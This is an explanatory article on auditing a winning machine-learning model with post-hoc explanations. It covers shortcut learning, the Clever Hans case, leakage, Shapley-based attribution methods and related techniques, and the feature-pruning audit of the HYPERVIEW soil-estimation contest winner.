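# Auditing a Winning Model with Post-hoc Explanations: Finding Shortcuts and Cutting Input Features

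## Why explain a model that has already won?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that an analyst computes after training, without changing the model. Analysts often use these explanations to audit a model that already scores well. They want to know which inputs the model relies on, whether those inputs are relevant to the task, and how many it could do without. The answers matter most just before the model is deployed, because it will be used under different conditions from those in which its test data was gathered.

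A machine-learning model is a program that takes in numbers and returns an answer, using a rule learned from examples instead of one written by a programmer. Each input number is called a feature. It may be a raw measurement, such as the brightness of one pixel, or something a developer has computed from many measurements. The developer normally divides the examples at random into a training set, used to learn the rule, and a test set, held back until the end to check the model on new examples. In a contest, the organisers keep the test answers to themselves, compare every team's predictions with them, and give each team one score, such as the share of correct answers or the average size of the error. The leaderboard ranks the teams by score.

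The leaderboard score is calculated only from the predictions and the true answers, so two models that give the same answers for different reasons get the same score. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, while the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task by recognizing shape, counting white pixels or looking only at position. The test pictures followed the same pattern, so they could not show which rule it had learned. It had learned position, and its performance fell to the level of guessing when the shapes appeared in other places.

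The same thing happens with serious tasks. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One, a language model that received only the question, got 55.3% right. Two systems that also received the picture scored lower, at 47.9% and 46.6%. On a block of 452 questions where the right answer was always yes, the text-only model scored 91.8%, and a program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100%. Lotfinia and colleagues checked which systems were using the picture by keeping each question fixed and swapping in another patient's X-ray with the opposite finding. One medical system, which answered yes to everything, changed none of its correct answers. Four others changed between 48% and 60% of theirs, so even these often kept an answer that the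 new picture contradicted.

The program that always prints "yes" is a simple, useful baseline. When the answer is a quantity, the equivalent is the constant predictor, which always outputs the training-set average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a constant predictor misses the phosphorus content of a field by 30 units on average. A contest winner that misses by 24 may be far ahead of the other teams, yet its error is only a fifth lower than that of a model that uses no input data.

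Research on contest winners tends to focus instead on how they won. *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) surveyed organisers, participants and winners of 80 biomedical imaging competitions held in 2021. Winning teams had spent 10% of their development time studying failure cases, against 5% for the rest, and 63% of the winners who answered had trained their models on several tasks at once. The study also compared winners and non-winners one characteristic at a time, but no difference stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, perhaps because that comparison included only 22 winners. Organisers reported that 43% of the winning algorithms beat the state of the art, but that only 11% of the competitions had solved the underlying problem.

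This is good advice for next year's entrants, but a hospital cannot learn from it which parts of a scan the winning model responds to. Eisenmann and colleagues warn that, with so many interdependent design choices, it is easy to credit a win to the wrong component. They considered ablation studies, in which researchers remove components from a model and measure the effect, but objected that these give insight only into the submitted solution and not into the strategy behind it. An auditor, however, wants to understand the submitted solution.

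### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery by his owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten. *Clever Hans* (1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, reports the experiments that settled the matter.

Pfungst's main test changed only what the questioner knew. He showed the horse numbered cards. In some trials the questioner knew the number, and in others nobody present did. He alternated the two conditions so that fatigue or confusion could not explain the failures. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums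 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the tests knowing the answer.

The horse was evidently picking up cues from the people around him. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, nobody could be sure in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered correctly in 72% of those. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans did not need to see the questioner. An experimenter who only partly hides a cue can easily conclude that the animal, or the model, does not use it.

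Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. Without knowing it, questioners started the tapping by bending forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and stopped it with a tiny upward jerk of the head when Hans reached the right number. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. In Pfungst's words, "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". An audit of a model likewise needs observation to suggest a cue and an intervention to test whether the model relies on it.

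Machine learning researchers have since adopted the horse's name. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses Pfungst's test alongside an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs, and notes that the classifier's high accuracy did not reveal this mechanism. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, uses the term "Clever Hans effect" for models that perform well by exploiting features that correlate with the labels but are unrelated to the task. It adds that there are still few systematic audits of such speech datasets.

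### Shortcuts and what they are confused with

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the benchmark data but is not part of the task and may fail elsewhere. For Hans, the shortcut was the movement of the questioner's head.

The literature defines a shortcut in two ways. Geirhos and colleagues define it by behaviour, as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines it by which input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the remaining features and the answer is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. An auditor needs new data from elsewhere to apply the first definition and a subject expert to apply the second, so auditors who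 have only the contest data mostly have to rely on the expert.

Some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds usually appear in front of water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A random split leaves both kinds in the training and test sets. As Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, this is why performance can stay high throughout development and then drop sharply in a new environment where the cue has changed or disappeared.

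Suppose a packing plant wants a model that predicts, from a photograph and some records, whether an apple is rotten inside. The staff happened to photograph most of the rotten apples in the evening, under a yellow lamp, and the model has learned to predict rot from yellow light. This is a shortcut, because it works on the test photographs, which come from the same sessions, but fails at a plant with different lamps.

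Overfitting shows up sooner. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of individual training examples. In the plant, it might have memorised the speckles on each rotten apple in the training set, and it would then do badly on any new apple, even one from the same evening under the same lamp. An ordinary test set exposes this, so overfitting is unlikely to explain a win on hidden test data, provided the teams could not keep resubmitting until a model happened to score well.

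Leakage, in its narrow sense, means that the inputs contain the answer. For example, the plant's records might include the time at which a worker threw an apple away, which only rotten apples would have. The model would then score almost perfectly on both training and test data but be useless on the packing line, where nobody has thrown anything away yet. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included the use of blood-pressure drugs. They found some type of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Their definition is wider and includes biased samples that other researchers would call shortcuts, so the two terms overlap. The narrow sense is more useful in an audit because a leaked answer has to be removed from the data before anyone can judge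 the model, whereas a model with a shortcut may still have learned part of the task.

A model may also rely on a few features because they are good ones. If the plant measures the density of each apple, and density settles nearly every case, a good model will ignore the other 300 numbers, and ignoring them will work at other plants too. A chart of feature importance will show one tall bar and many short ones for this model, just as it does for the one that learned the yellow lamp. A short list of influential features is therefore no evidence of a fault, and somebody who knows about apples has to look at what is on the list. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about leakage. They say that whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem, and they ask researchers to justify each choice from knowledge of the field. In the bird example of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,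 and Confounders*, for instance, the background is spurious for classifying birds by their own characteristics but relevant for classifying them by habitat.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor's basic instrument is attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. SHAP, a family of methods built on the Shapley value from game theory, is among the most popular ways of computing such scores. A second instrument is feature pruning: the auditor drops some of the input features and trains again on the rest. (Engineers also speak of pruning when they remove weights, the internal numbers of a neural network, which is a different operation.)

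Some researchers call this kind of audit "red teaming", a term more familiar from deliberate attempts to provoke failures in chatbots and image generators, although the audit involves no attacker. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) use the term in *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* for their audit of the model that won HYPERVIEW, a contest in estimating soil properties from aerial images.

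1. Check the errors. The auditor compares predictions with true answers case by case, looks for groups of cases where the model does badly, and sets the overall error beside that of the constant predictor.
2. Compute attributions for many examples. A single prediction may be untypical.
3. Summarise them. The usual summary, called global importance, is the mean or sum of the absolute values for each feature. Without the absolute values, a feature that pushes some predictions up and others down could appear to do nothing.
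4. Form a hypothesis about what the model uses, and put it in a form that could turn out false. "The model relies on the colour of the light" implies that it will do about as well on photographs with the apple blacked out.
5. Remove inputs to test the hypothesis. The auditor can hide them from the existing model and watch its output, or delete them from the data and train a new model. Hiding them bears on what this particular model depends on, while retraining bears on what the remaining data can support. A new model without access to colour might still recognise the evening sessions by their shadows.
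6. Measure the loss of accuracy, on test data that played no part in choosing the features. Kapoor and Narayanan list feature selection on the full dataset as a form of leakage in its own right, and an auditor who picks the best few features with the test set in view commits it.
7. Decide what to do. A model that leans on a few sound features may be a candidate for a smaller and cheaper replacement. One that leans on the lamp needs new photographs, or at the least a warning to any plant with different lighting.

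## How do attribution methods estimate what a model relies on?

If a model only adds its features together, dividing the credit for a prediction among them is easy because each feature has its own term in the sum. But in most contest-winning models, the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, so the analyst needs a rule for dividing joint effects among them.

The best-studied rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the features are the players and the prediction is what they produce together.

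### The Shapley value

An invented model has two features, a and b, and predicts f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 2ab. The features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average prediction is 13.5. For an example with a = b = 1, the model predicts 18. An auditor wants to know how much of the extra 4.5 comes from a and how much from b.

The calculation starts with a value function, v(S), which is the average prediction when only the features in the set S are known. There are four such sets here.

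- An observer who knows neither feature expects 13.5.
- Knowing that a = 1 reduces the model to 14 + 4b, which averages 16.
- Knowing that b = 1 reduces it to 12 + 6a, which averages 15.
- Knowing both gives the prediction itself, 18.

The two features can be revealed one at a time in either order. If a comes first, it raises the expected prediction by 2.5 (from 13.5 to 16), and b then adds 2. If b comes first, it adds 1.5, and a then adds 3. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 2.75 for a and 1.75 for b.

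With p features there are p! possible orders. Many of them place the same set S ahead of feature i and so give the same change, which means that the average can be written as a weighted sum over sets:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half.

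In any single order, the changes add up to the actual prediction minus the average one. The attributions therefore always add up to this difference too, here 2.75 + 1.75 = 4.5. In this example, the term 4a is 2 above its average and 2b is 1 above. The joint effect, 2ab, is 1.5 above its average, and the rule splits this equally, giving each feature 0.75.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares from two games add when the games are added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this result to machine learning under the name SHAP and showed that six existing explanation methods had the same additive form. The proof takes v as given, so an analyst still has to decide what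 it means for a feature to be unknown. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say this is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

### When features are correlated

Now suppose the model is f = 4a and b always equals a in the data. The average prediction is 2 and the prediction at a = b = 1 is 4, so there are 2 units to divide between a and b. The model doesn't use b, but anyone who knows b also knows a. There are two common ways to define v when only b is known.

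The conditional version averages the model's output over the examples that match the known values. Every example with b = 1 also has a = 1, so this average, v, is 4 when only b is known. Whichever feature comes first raises v from 2 to 4 and the other adds nothing, so each feature gets 1 on average.

The interventional version fixes the known features and draws the others at random from the data, ignoring any connection between the two groups. With b fixed at 1, a is still 0 or 1 equally often, so v stays at 2. Learning b never changes v, so the attributions are 2 for a and 0 for b.

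Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional average but approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional average. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an example like this one to argue that the approximation was the right quantity, and warned other researchers against "improving" it. They reasoned that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the things the inputs describe. Typing a different b into the program would not change its output.

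In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied that the choice depends on the question. The interventional version is for finding which inputs would change this model's output if someone altered them. The conditional version is for finding how much each feature reveals about the prediction, directly or through its connections with other features. For example, the models 4a and 2a + 2b give identical predictions as long as b equals a. The conditional version attributes 1 to each feature in both models, while the interventional version attributes 2 to a and 0 to b in the first model, and 1 to each in the second.

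Chen and colleagues tested both versions on real data. In a loan model, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was nearly certain in advance, because for a linear model the interventional attribution is exactly the change that this replacement produces. Their second, more informative test used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and trained a linear model that keeps only a few features. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated gene.

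An auditor asking what a model depends on will usually want the interventional version, but the conditional one can still expose a proxy. When Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on four features and left out body mass index, the conditional method still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with waist size and the other inputs. The same effect could show that a lending model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers excluded.

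*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a drawback of each version. The conditional version requires an additional model of how the features relate to one another, while the interventional version feeds the model inputs unlike its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots such inputs for two correlated features, and some lie well outside the region covered by the training data. The model has to extrapolate at those points, and the attributions include the extrapolated outputs.

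### TreeSHAP

The number of sets doubles with every added feature. According to Sarpong and Commey, exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The smallest version of the HYPERVIEW winner has 1,200 features, so the number of sets has 362 digits. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, samples sets, computes v for each and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. It works for any model because it only needs to run the model, but its estimates vary with the sample.

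Analysts can feasibly calculate exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, and each route through it ends in a leaf that holds a number. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, and a gradient-boosted model adds them up. Shapley values combine in the same way, so an analyst can calculate them for each tree separately and then average or add them.

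TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, works as follows.

1. To find v(S) for one set, send the example down the tree. At a test on a known feature, follow the branch that the example takes. At a test on an unknown feature, follow both branches and weight them by the share of training examples that went each way.
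2. Do this for all sets in one pass. At each branch, record what proportion of the sets of each size would arrive there. The sizes have to stay separate because the Shapley weight depends on them.
3. At each leaf, use these proportions to work out how much the leaf's number adds to or subtracts from every feature tested on the way down.

Running the first step separately for every set takes time proportional to T × L × 2ᴹ, for T trees with up to L leaves each and M features. TreeSHAP takes time proportional to only T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the D² factor to D.

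The weighting in the first step makes this the "path-dependent" form of TreeSHAP. It is meant to compute the conditional version but only approximates it. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) points out that the weights implicitly treat the feature in each test as independent of the remaining ones. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that the result can also depend on how the tree is built. Suppose that b equals a in nearly all the training data and that two trees both compute 4a for every input. One tests only a. The other tests b first and then a on each side. At a = b = 1, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives a and b attributions of 2 and 0 for the first tree, but about 1 and 1 for the second.

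Another form, called interventional, compares the example with a set of background examples and averages the results. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives its running time as T × R × L for R background examples, and uses 200 of them. Which form an analyst gets depends on the software settings. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) notes that the SHAP library uses the interventional form by default whenever the analyst supplies a reference dataset. The library's current documentation gives "auto" as the default for its tree explainer, while the shapiq library defaults to the path-dependent form. An audit that reports only "SHAP values" therefore omits which form it used, which a reader needs to know.

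### Permutation importance

Permutation importance skips the single prediction and measures a feature's worth to the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles one column of the test data, so that each example receives some other example's value for that feature, and runs the model again:

importance of feature j = error after shuffling j − error before

This requires the true answers but no access to the model's internals. The result depends on the error measure. Suppose that the first model above, f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 2ab, predicts perfectly. Shuffling a leaves half the examples with the value they already had. In the other half, the prediction moves by 4 or 6, depending on b. The average absolute error therefore rises from 0 to 2.5, while shuffling b raises it to only 1.5. If the analyst squares the errors before averaging, the figures become 13 and 5, so a's score is 2.6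 times b's instead of 1.7 times.

Shuffling also breaks the connections between features, so the method shares the main weakness of interventional SHAP. If b always equals a, shuffling one of them tests the model on pairs that never occur. It can also make duplicate features look less important than they are. For the model 2a + 2b, shuffling either feature alone does half the damage that shuffling a does to the model 4a, because the other copy still carries the right value.

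Tree libraries usually report a third score, called gain, which is the total reduction in training error from all the splits on a feature. Gain requires no computation beyond training, but it can fall when a feature starts to matter more. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues compared two small trees that predict a risk score. The first gives 80 to people with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. The second is the same except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough. Cough matters more in the second tree, but if the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, its share of the total gain falls from two thirds to 44%. This happens because gain depends on the order of the splits, and the second tree splits on cough first. SHAP and permutation importance both correctly rank cough above fever in the second tree.

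### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow another approach, because software can compute their gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls as one input changes slightly. The gradient alone is a poor attribution because it can be close to zero even for a feature that produced the result. This happens when the feature has already pushed the output up to a plateau, where increasing the feature further makes no difference.

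Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by adding up gradients over a journey. The analyst picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the prediction for the input minus the prediction for the baseline.

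The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. Let a and b in the first model take any value between 0 and 1, and explain the same prediction of 18. From a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 5 and 3. From (½, ½), the average example, they are 2.75 and 1.75, which happen to equal the Shapley values for this simple formula. From (1, 0), they are 0 and 4, where a gets 0 because its value has not changed. All three results are valid because each explains the difference from a different starting point. Sarpong and Commey make this point with a similar example and conclude that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices.

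With the usual black baseline for images, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for a black pixel, so that pixel gets no credit even if its darkness determined the model's answer. One remedy is to average over many baselines drawn from the training data, which requires choosing a set of background examples instead of a single baseline.

The method needs gradients, and a random forest has no useful ones. Its output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

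### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards through a neural network. It starts with the output as the total "relevance" and passes it down layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Each neuron shares its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

In this formula, xᵢ is the activity of the lower neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to the upper neuron j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the inputs' relevances add up to the output. The calculation takes only one backward pass, but the analyst needs every weight and activation in the network.

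The main choice here is the rule for sharing a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 receives contributions of 6 and −4. The basic rule passes down relevances of 6 and −4. This rule divides by the sum of the contributions, so the relevances become very large when the contributions almost cancel. A common variant, the ε-rule, limits this by adding a small constant to the denominator. Another variant, the γ-rule, boosts positive contributions. If it doubles them, the same neuron passes down 3 and −1, which makes the opposing evidence much less visible.

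Analysts using LRP often apply different rules in different layers. Sarpong and Commey report that this gives maps more faithful to the model than any single rule does. They also warn that some rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. LRP is still used for shortcut audits. Delzer and Bender used its heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its relevance, to identify the strategies their image classifiers had learned.

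### From single predictions to the whole model

An analyst estimates global importance by combining the attributions for many single predictions. The first model has only four possible examples, and their Shapley values are as follows.

| a | b | Prediction | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 | +2.75 | +1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | +2.25 | −1.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 | −2.75 | +1.25 |
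| 0 | 0 | 10 | −2.25 | −1.25 |

Both columns average zero, but the mean absolute value is 2.5 for a and 1.5 for b. Zaigrajew and colleagues sum the absolute values instead of averaging them, which gives the same ranking.

This number measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not it moves them closer to the truth, so a feature that the model has learned to misuse can score highly. An analyst can find out which features help by attributing the model's error instead of its predictions. Lundberg and colleagues did this in 2019 with a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through a simulated deployment. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms jumped immediately. The same charts also revealed a real, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's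 records.

Global importance is also an imperfect guide to pruning. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley conditions do not guarantee a good choice of features to keep. For example, if features a and b are identical and the model uses both, they may rank first and second, and an auditor who keeps the top two then keeps the same information twice.

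Because attributions add, an analyst can also sum them over a group of features. Zaigrajew and colleagues combined the features computed from the same band (a narrow range of wavelengths recorded by the camera) and those produced by the same mathematical transformation. The result depends on the order of operations. Summing a and b within each row of the table and then averaging the absolute totals gives 2.5 for the pair. Adding their global importances gives 4, because this ignores the cancellation in rows where a and b have opposite signs. Adding global importances also favours large groups, since a hundred tiny attributions of mixed sign can add up to a large total.

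The attributions of several features don't always add up to the attribution they would get if treated as a single feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when three features are all present, and 0 otherwise. Relative to an input with none of them, each feature gets a third of the credit, so two of them get two thirds in total. If those two were treated as one feature, they would split the credit equally with the remaining feature and get half.

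Pixels are harder to summarise, because the same pixel shows different things in different photographs. Delzer and Bender used a tool called SpRAy, which clusters the heatmaps of many images so that a person can identify the model's strategy in each cluster. They found that it struggled with complex features and with groups that had very few examples, and rare exceptions to a shortcut form such a group.

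### Beeswarm and dependence plots

A beeswarm plot shows whether a feature changes every prediction slightly or a few predictions a lot, which a bar chart of global importance cannot show. It has one row for each feature, with the most important at the top, and each row has one dot for every example. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour runs from blue for a low feature value to red for a high one. Dots pile up where many examples have similar attributions.

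In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues drew this plot for a model that predicted deaths over 20 years from 14 features of 9,932 people. Age had the top row, and its colour changed smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right, so the predicted risk rose steadily with age. Blood pressure had a large effect only on the minority of people with high readings, who formed a long tail to the right. In the apple plant from the previous section, the row for yellow light would probably show two clumps, one for the evening photographs and one for the rest.

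A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical. A rising line means that larger values push the prediction up, and a flat stretch means that the model does not distinguish between values in that range. Vertical spread at a single value indicates an interaction. In the table, examples with a = 1 have attributions of 2.75 or 2.25, depending on b. A refinement called SHAP interaction values splits these attributions into a main effect of 2.5 for a and an interaction of +0.25 when b = 1 or −0.25 when b = 0. In the mortality model, colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

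These plots describe the model's output, but Lundberg and colleagues sometimes make claims about actual risk, as when they write that extreme measurements "can significantly raise your risk of death". The plot shows only that such measurements raise the risk the model predicts. If the model had learned a shortcut, the plot would show it in the same way.

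## What did the audit of the HYPERVIEW winner do and find?

Zaigrajew and colleagues applied SHAP, the plots described above and feature pruning to the HYPERVIEW winner, which estimates soil nutrients from an aerial image of a field. They rebuilt it using only 3 to 6 of its 1,200 to 3,026 features, and its average error rose by at most 5%. They did not establish what in the soil those features respond to, or whether the features would work on other farms.

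### The contest

HYPERVIEW ran from 9 February to 1 July 2022. Its organisers included the European Space Agency and KP Labs, a Polish space company. To find out how much fertiliser a field needs, farmers usually have to collect soil samples and send them to a laboratory, which is slow and expensive. The organisers wanted an algorithm that could estimate what the laboratory measures from a hyperspectral image, which records brightness in a hundred or more narrow bands instead of the three colours of an ordinary photograph. They planned to run it on Intuition-1, a small KP Labs satellite, because sending whole hyperspectral images to the ground takes too much time and money. The winners' prize was a place on the satellite. DKRZ (2022), the German computing centre where two of the winners worked, valued the prize at about 50,000 euros.

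*Estimating Soil Parameters From Hyperspectral Images* (Nalepa, Tulczyjew and colleagues, 2024) describes the data. An aircraft recorded the fields from about 2,600 metres on 3 March 2021, in cloudless weather and at a resolution of 2 metres. The organisers kept the 150 bands between 462 and 942 nanometres, which run from blue light to the near infrared and match the range of the satellite's camera. They divided the 2,886 fields into 1,732 for training and 1,154 for testing, with no overlap between fields.

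The true soil values came from samples collected between August and November 2020. Each field supplied 12 samples, which were mixed before a laboratory measured phosphorus pentoxide, potassium oxide, magnesium and acidity (pH), so each field has a single value for each property even if its soil varies. The samples were taken three to seven months before the images. The single values and the time gap probably limit how accurate any model could be on this data.

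Of 159 registered teams, 46 submitted predictions. The organisers scored them by mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between prediction and truth, and compared it with the MSE of the constant predictor:

score = average over the four soil properties of (model's MSE / constant predictor's MSE)

A perfect model scores 0, and the constant predictor scores 1. Teams could submit every 12 hours, but until the contest closed they saw only their scores on a random half of the test fields. On that half, the team in 28th place scored 0.989, barely better than the constant predictor, and the last team scored 2.119.

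The winner was EagleEyes, a team from three German research institutes. Its submitted predictions scored 0.789 on the full test set. The organisers got 0.795 when they ran the team's code, and this became the official score. The runner-up scored 0.808. The winner's 0.795 breaks down as follows.

| Soil property | Constant predictor's MSE | EagleEyes' MSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 948.5 | 805.4 | 0.85 |
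| Potassium | 3,694.7 | 2,694.2 | 0.73 |
| Magnesium | 1,668.7 | 1,413.2 | 0.85 |
| pH | 0.070 | 0.053 | 0.75 |

So the best of 46 teams removed about a fifth of the squared error that remains when a program ignores the image altogether.

### The winning entry

EagleEyes did not give its model the raw image. The team first averaged the reflectance (the share of light that the ground reflects) over all the pixels of a field, separately for each band. This gave a curve of 150 points. They then computed further features from the curve:

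- gradients, which measure how quickly reflectance changes from one band to the next, how quickly that change itself changes, and so on to the third order;
- a wavelet transform, which separates the broad shape of the curve from its finer detail at four scales;
- a Fourier transform, which describes the curve as a sum of waves.

Another group of features came from the image of each band before averaging. A singular value decomposition treats the grid of pixels as a matrix and breaks it into simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In a uniform field, one pattern accounts for nearly all of the image. The team kept the five largest singular values in each band and the ratio of the first to the second, then took a Fourier transform of the 150 ratios. This gives eight numbers per band, or 1,200 features, half of the model's 2,400. Zaigrajew and colleagues call these the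 spatial features because they depend on how brightness varies across the field.

The winning model combined a random forest with a nearest-neighbours method, which predicts a field's values from those of the most similar training fields. The team handled small and large images differently because about a third were only 11 by 11 pixels. They enlarged the training set by cropping small pieces from the larger images and adding a little random noise. They also tried a vision transformer, a large neural network, which did slightly worse and would have been harder to run on a satellite.

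### Which model did the audit examine?

Zaigrajew and colleagues audited four versions of the EagleEyes model. Two used the contest's 150 bands, and two used 192 bands chosen to match the satellite's camera more closely. Only one version in each pair had the spatial features. Every version contains a separate model for each of the four soil properties, so there were 16 models.

The audit's diagram shows each of these as a random forest, with no nearest-neighbours part. DKRZ also described the winning algorithm as a random forest. But Nalepa and colleagues, who include three members of EagleEyes, say that the hybrid produced the winning score. The difference affects the choice of audit method because TreeSHAP works only on trees, so auditing the full hybrid would have required a slower method for the nearest-neighbours part.

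The error figures don't match either. For the version with all 2,400 features, Zaigrajew and colleagues report mean absolute errors (MAE, the average size of an error) 17% to 26% higher than those Nalepa and colleagues report for the winning entry, and slightly higher even than those of the constant predictor. The missing nearest-neighbours part, different training settings or a different set of test fields could each explain some of the difference, but neither paper discusses it. It would be safest to treat the audited models as similar but not identical to the winner. Zaigrajew and colleagues themselves describe the winner only as an "inspiration" for the model on the satellite.

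### The narrow range of predictions

Zaigrajew and colleagues began the audit by examining the errors, plotting predicted against true values for all four versions. About 90% of the predictions fell within a narrow range. The errors averaged zero and followed a bell curve, but many were large, especially for fields with unusual soil. For these fields, the models predicted values much closer to the average than the true ones. Outliers made up less than 5% of the data, and most of those for phosphorus, potassium and magnesium were unusually high.

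Zaigrajew and colleagues call this a critical finding and suggest that the models' reliance on few features probably caused it. There is a simpler explanation. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by staying near the average when its inputs tell it little. Suppose that its predictions are correct on average, so that fields predicted to have a value of 80 really do average 80. Then the spread of the predictions follows from the score:

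variance of predictions = (1 − MSE ratio) × variance of true values

EagleEyes' ratio for phosphorus was 0.85, so the standard deviation of its predictions should be about √0.15, or 39%, of that of the true values (roughly 12 against 31). Any well-calibrated model with this score would have a similarly narrow range of predictions, whether it used three features or all 2,400.

The other entries provide similar evidence. Nalepa and colleagues plotted the errors of the top five teams, including one that used a neural network directly on the images. The pattern was much the same for each team, with the largest errors on fields rich in phosphorus, potassium or magnesium. The organisers attribute this to the shortage of such fields in the training data.

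The plots show that the model is least reliable on the fields that differ most from the average. This weakness matters to a farmer, but the plots don't establish that the choice of features caused it.

### What the Shapley values showed

Zaigrajew and colleagues next ranked the features by global importance for each soil property and drew beeswarm plots of the phosphorus models. They report three main results.

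1. Each model relied mainly on less than 1% of its features.
2. The four versions favoured different features.
3. In versions with more features, importance was spread more evenly among them.

They take this as a hint of underfitting, meaning that the model is too simple to capture patterns in the data. Correlated features could produce the same results. The contest's bands are only about 3 nanometres apart, so neighbouring bands carry almost the same information, and the features computed from them overlap even more. A random forest can use any of several near-duplicates with little effect on its accuracy, and a slightly different set of bands could easily change which one ranks highest. To demonstrate underfitting, an auditor would have to show that a more flexible model does better on the same data. In the one relevant comparison from the contest, the more flexible model, EagleEyes' own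 vision transformer, did slightly worse.

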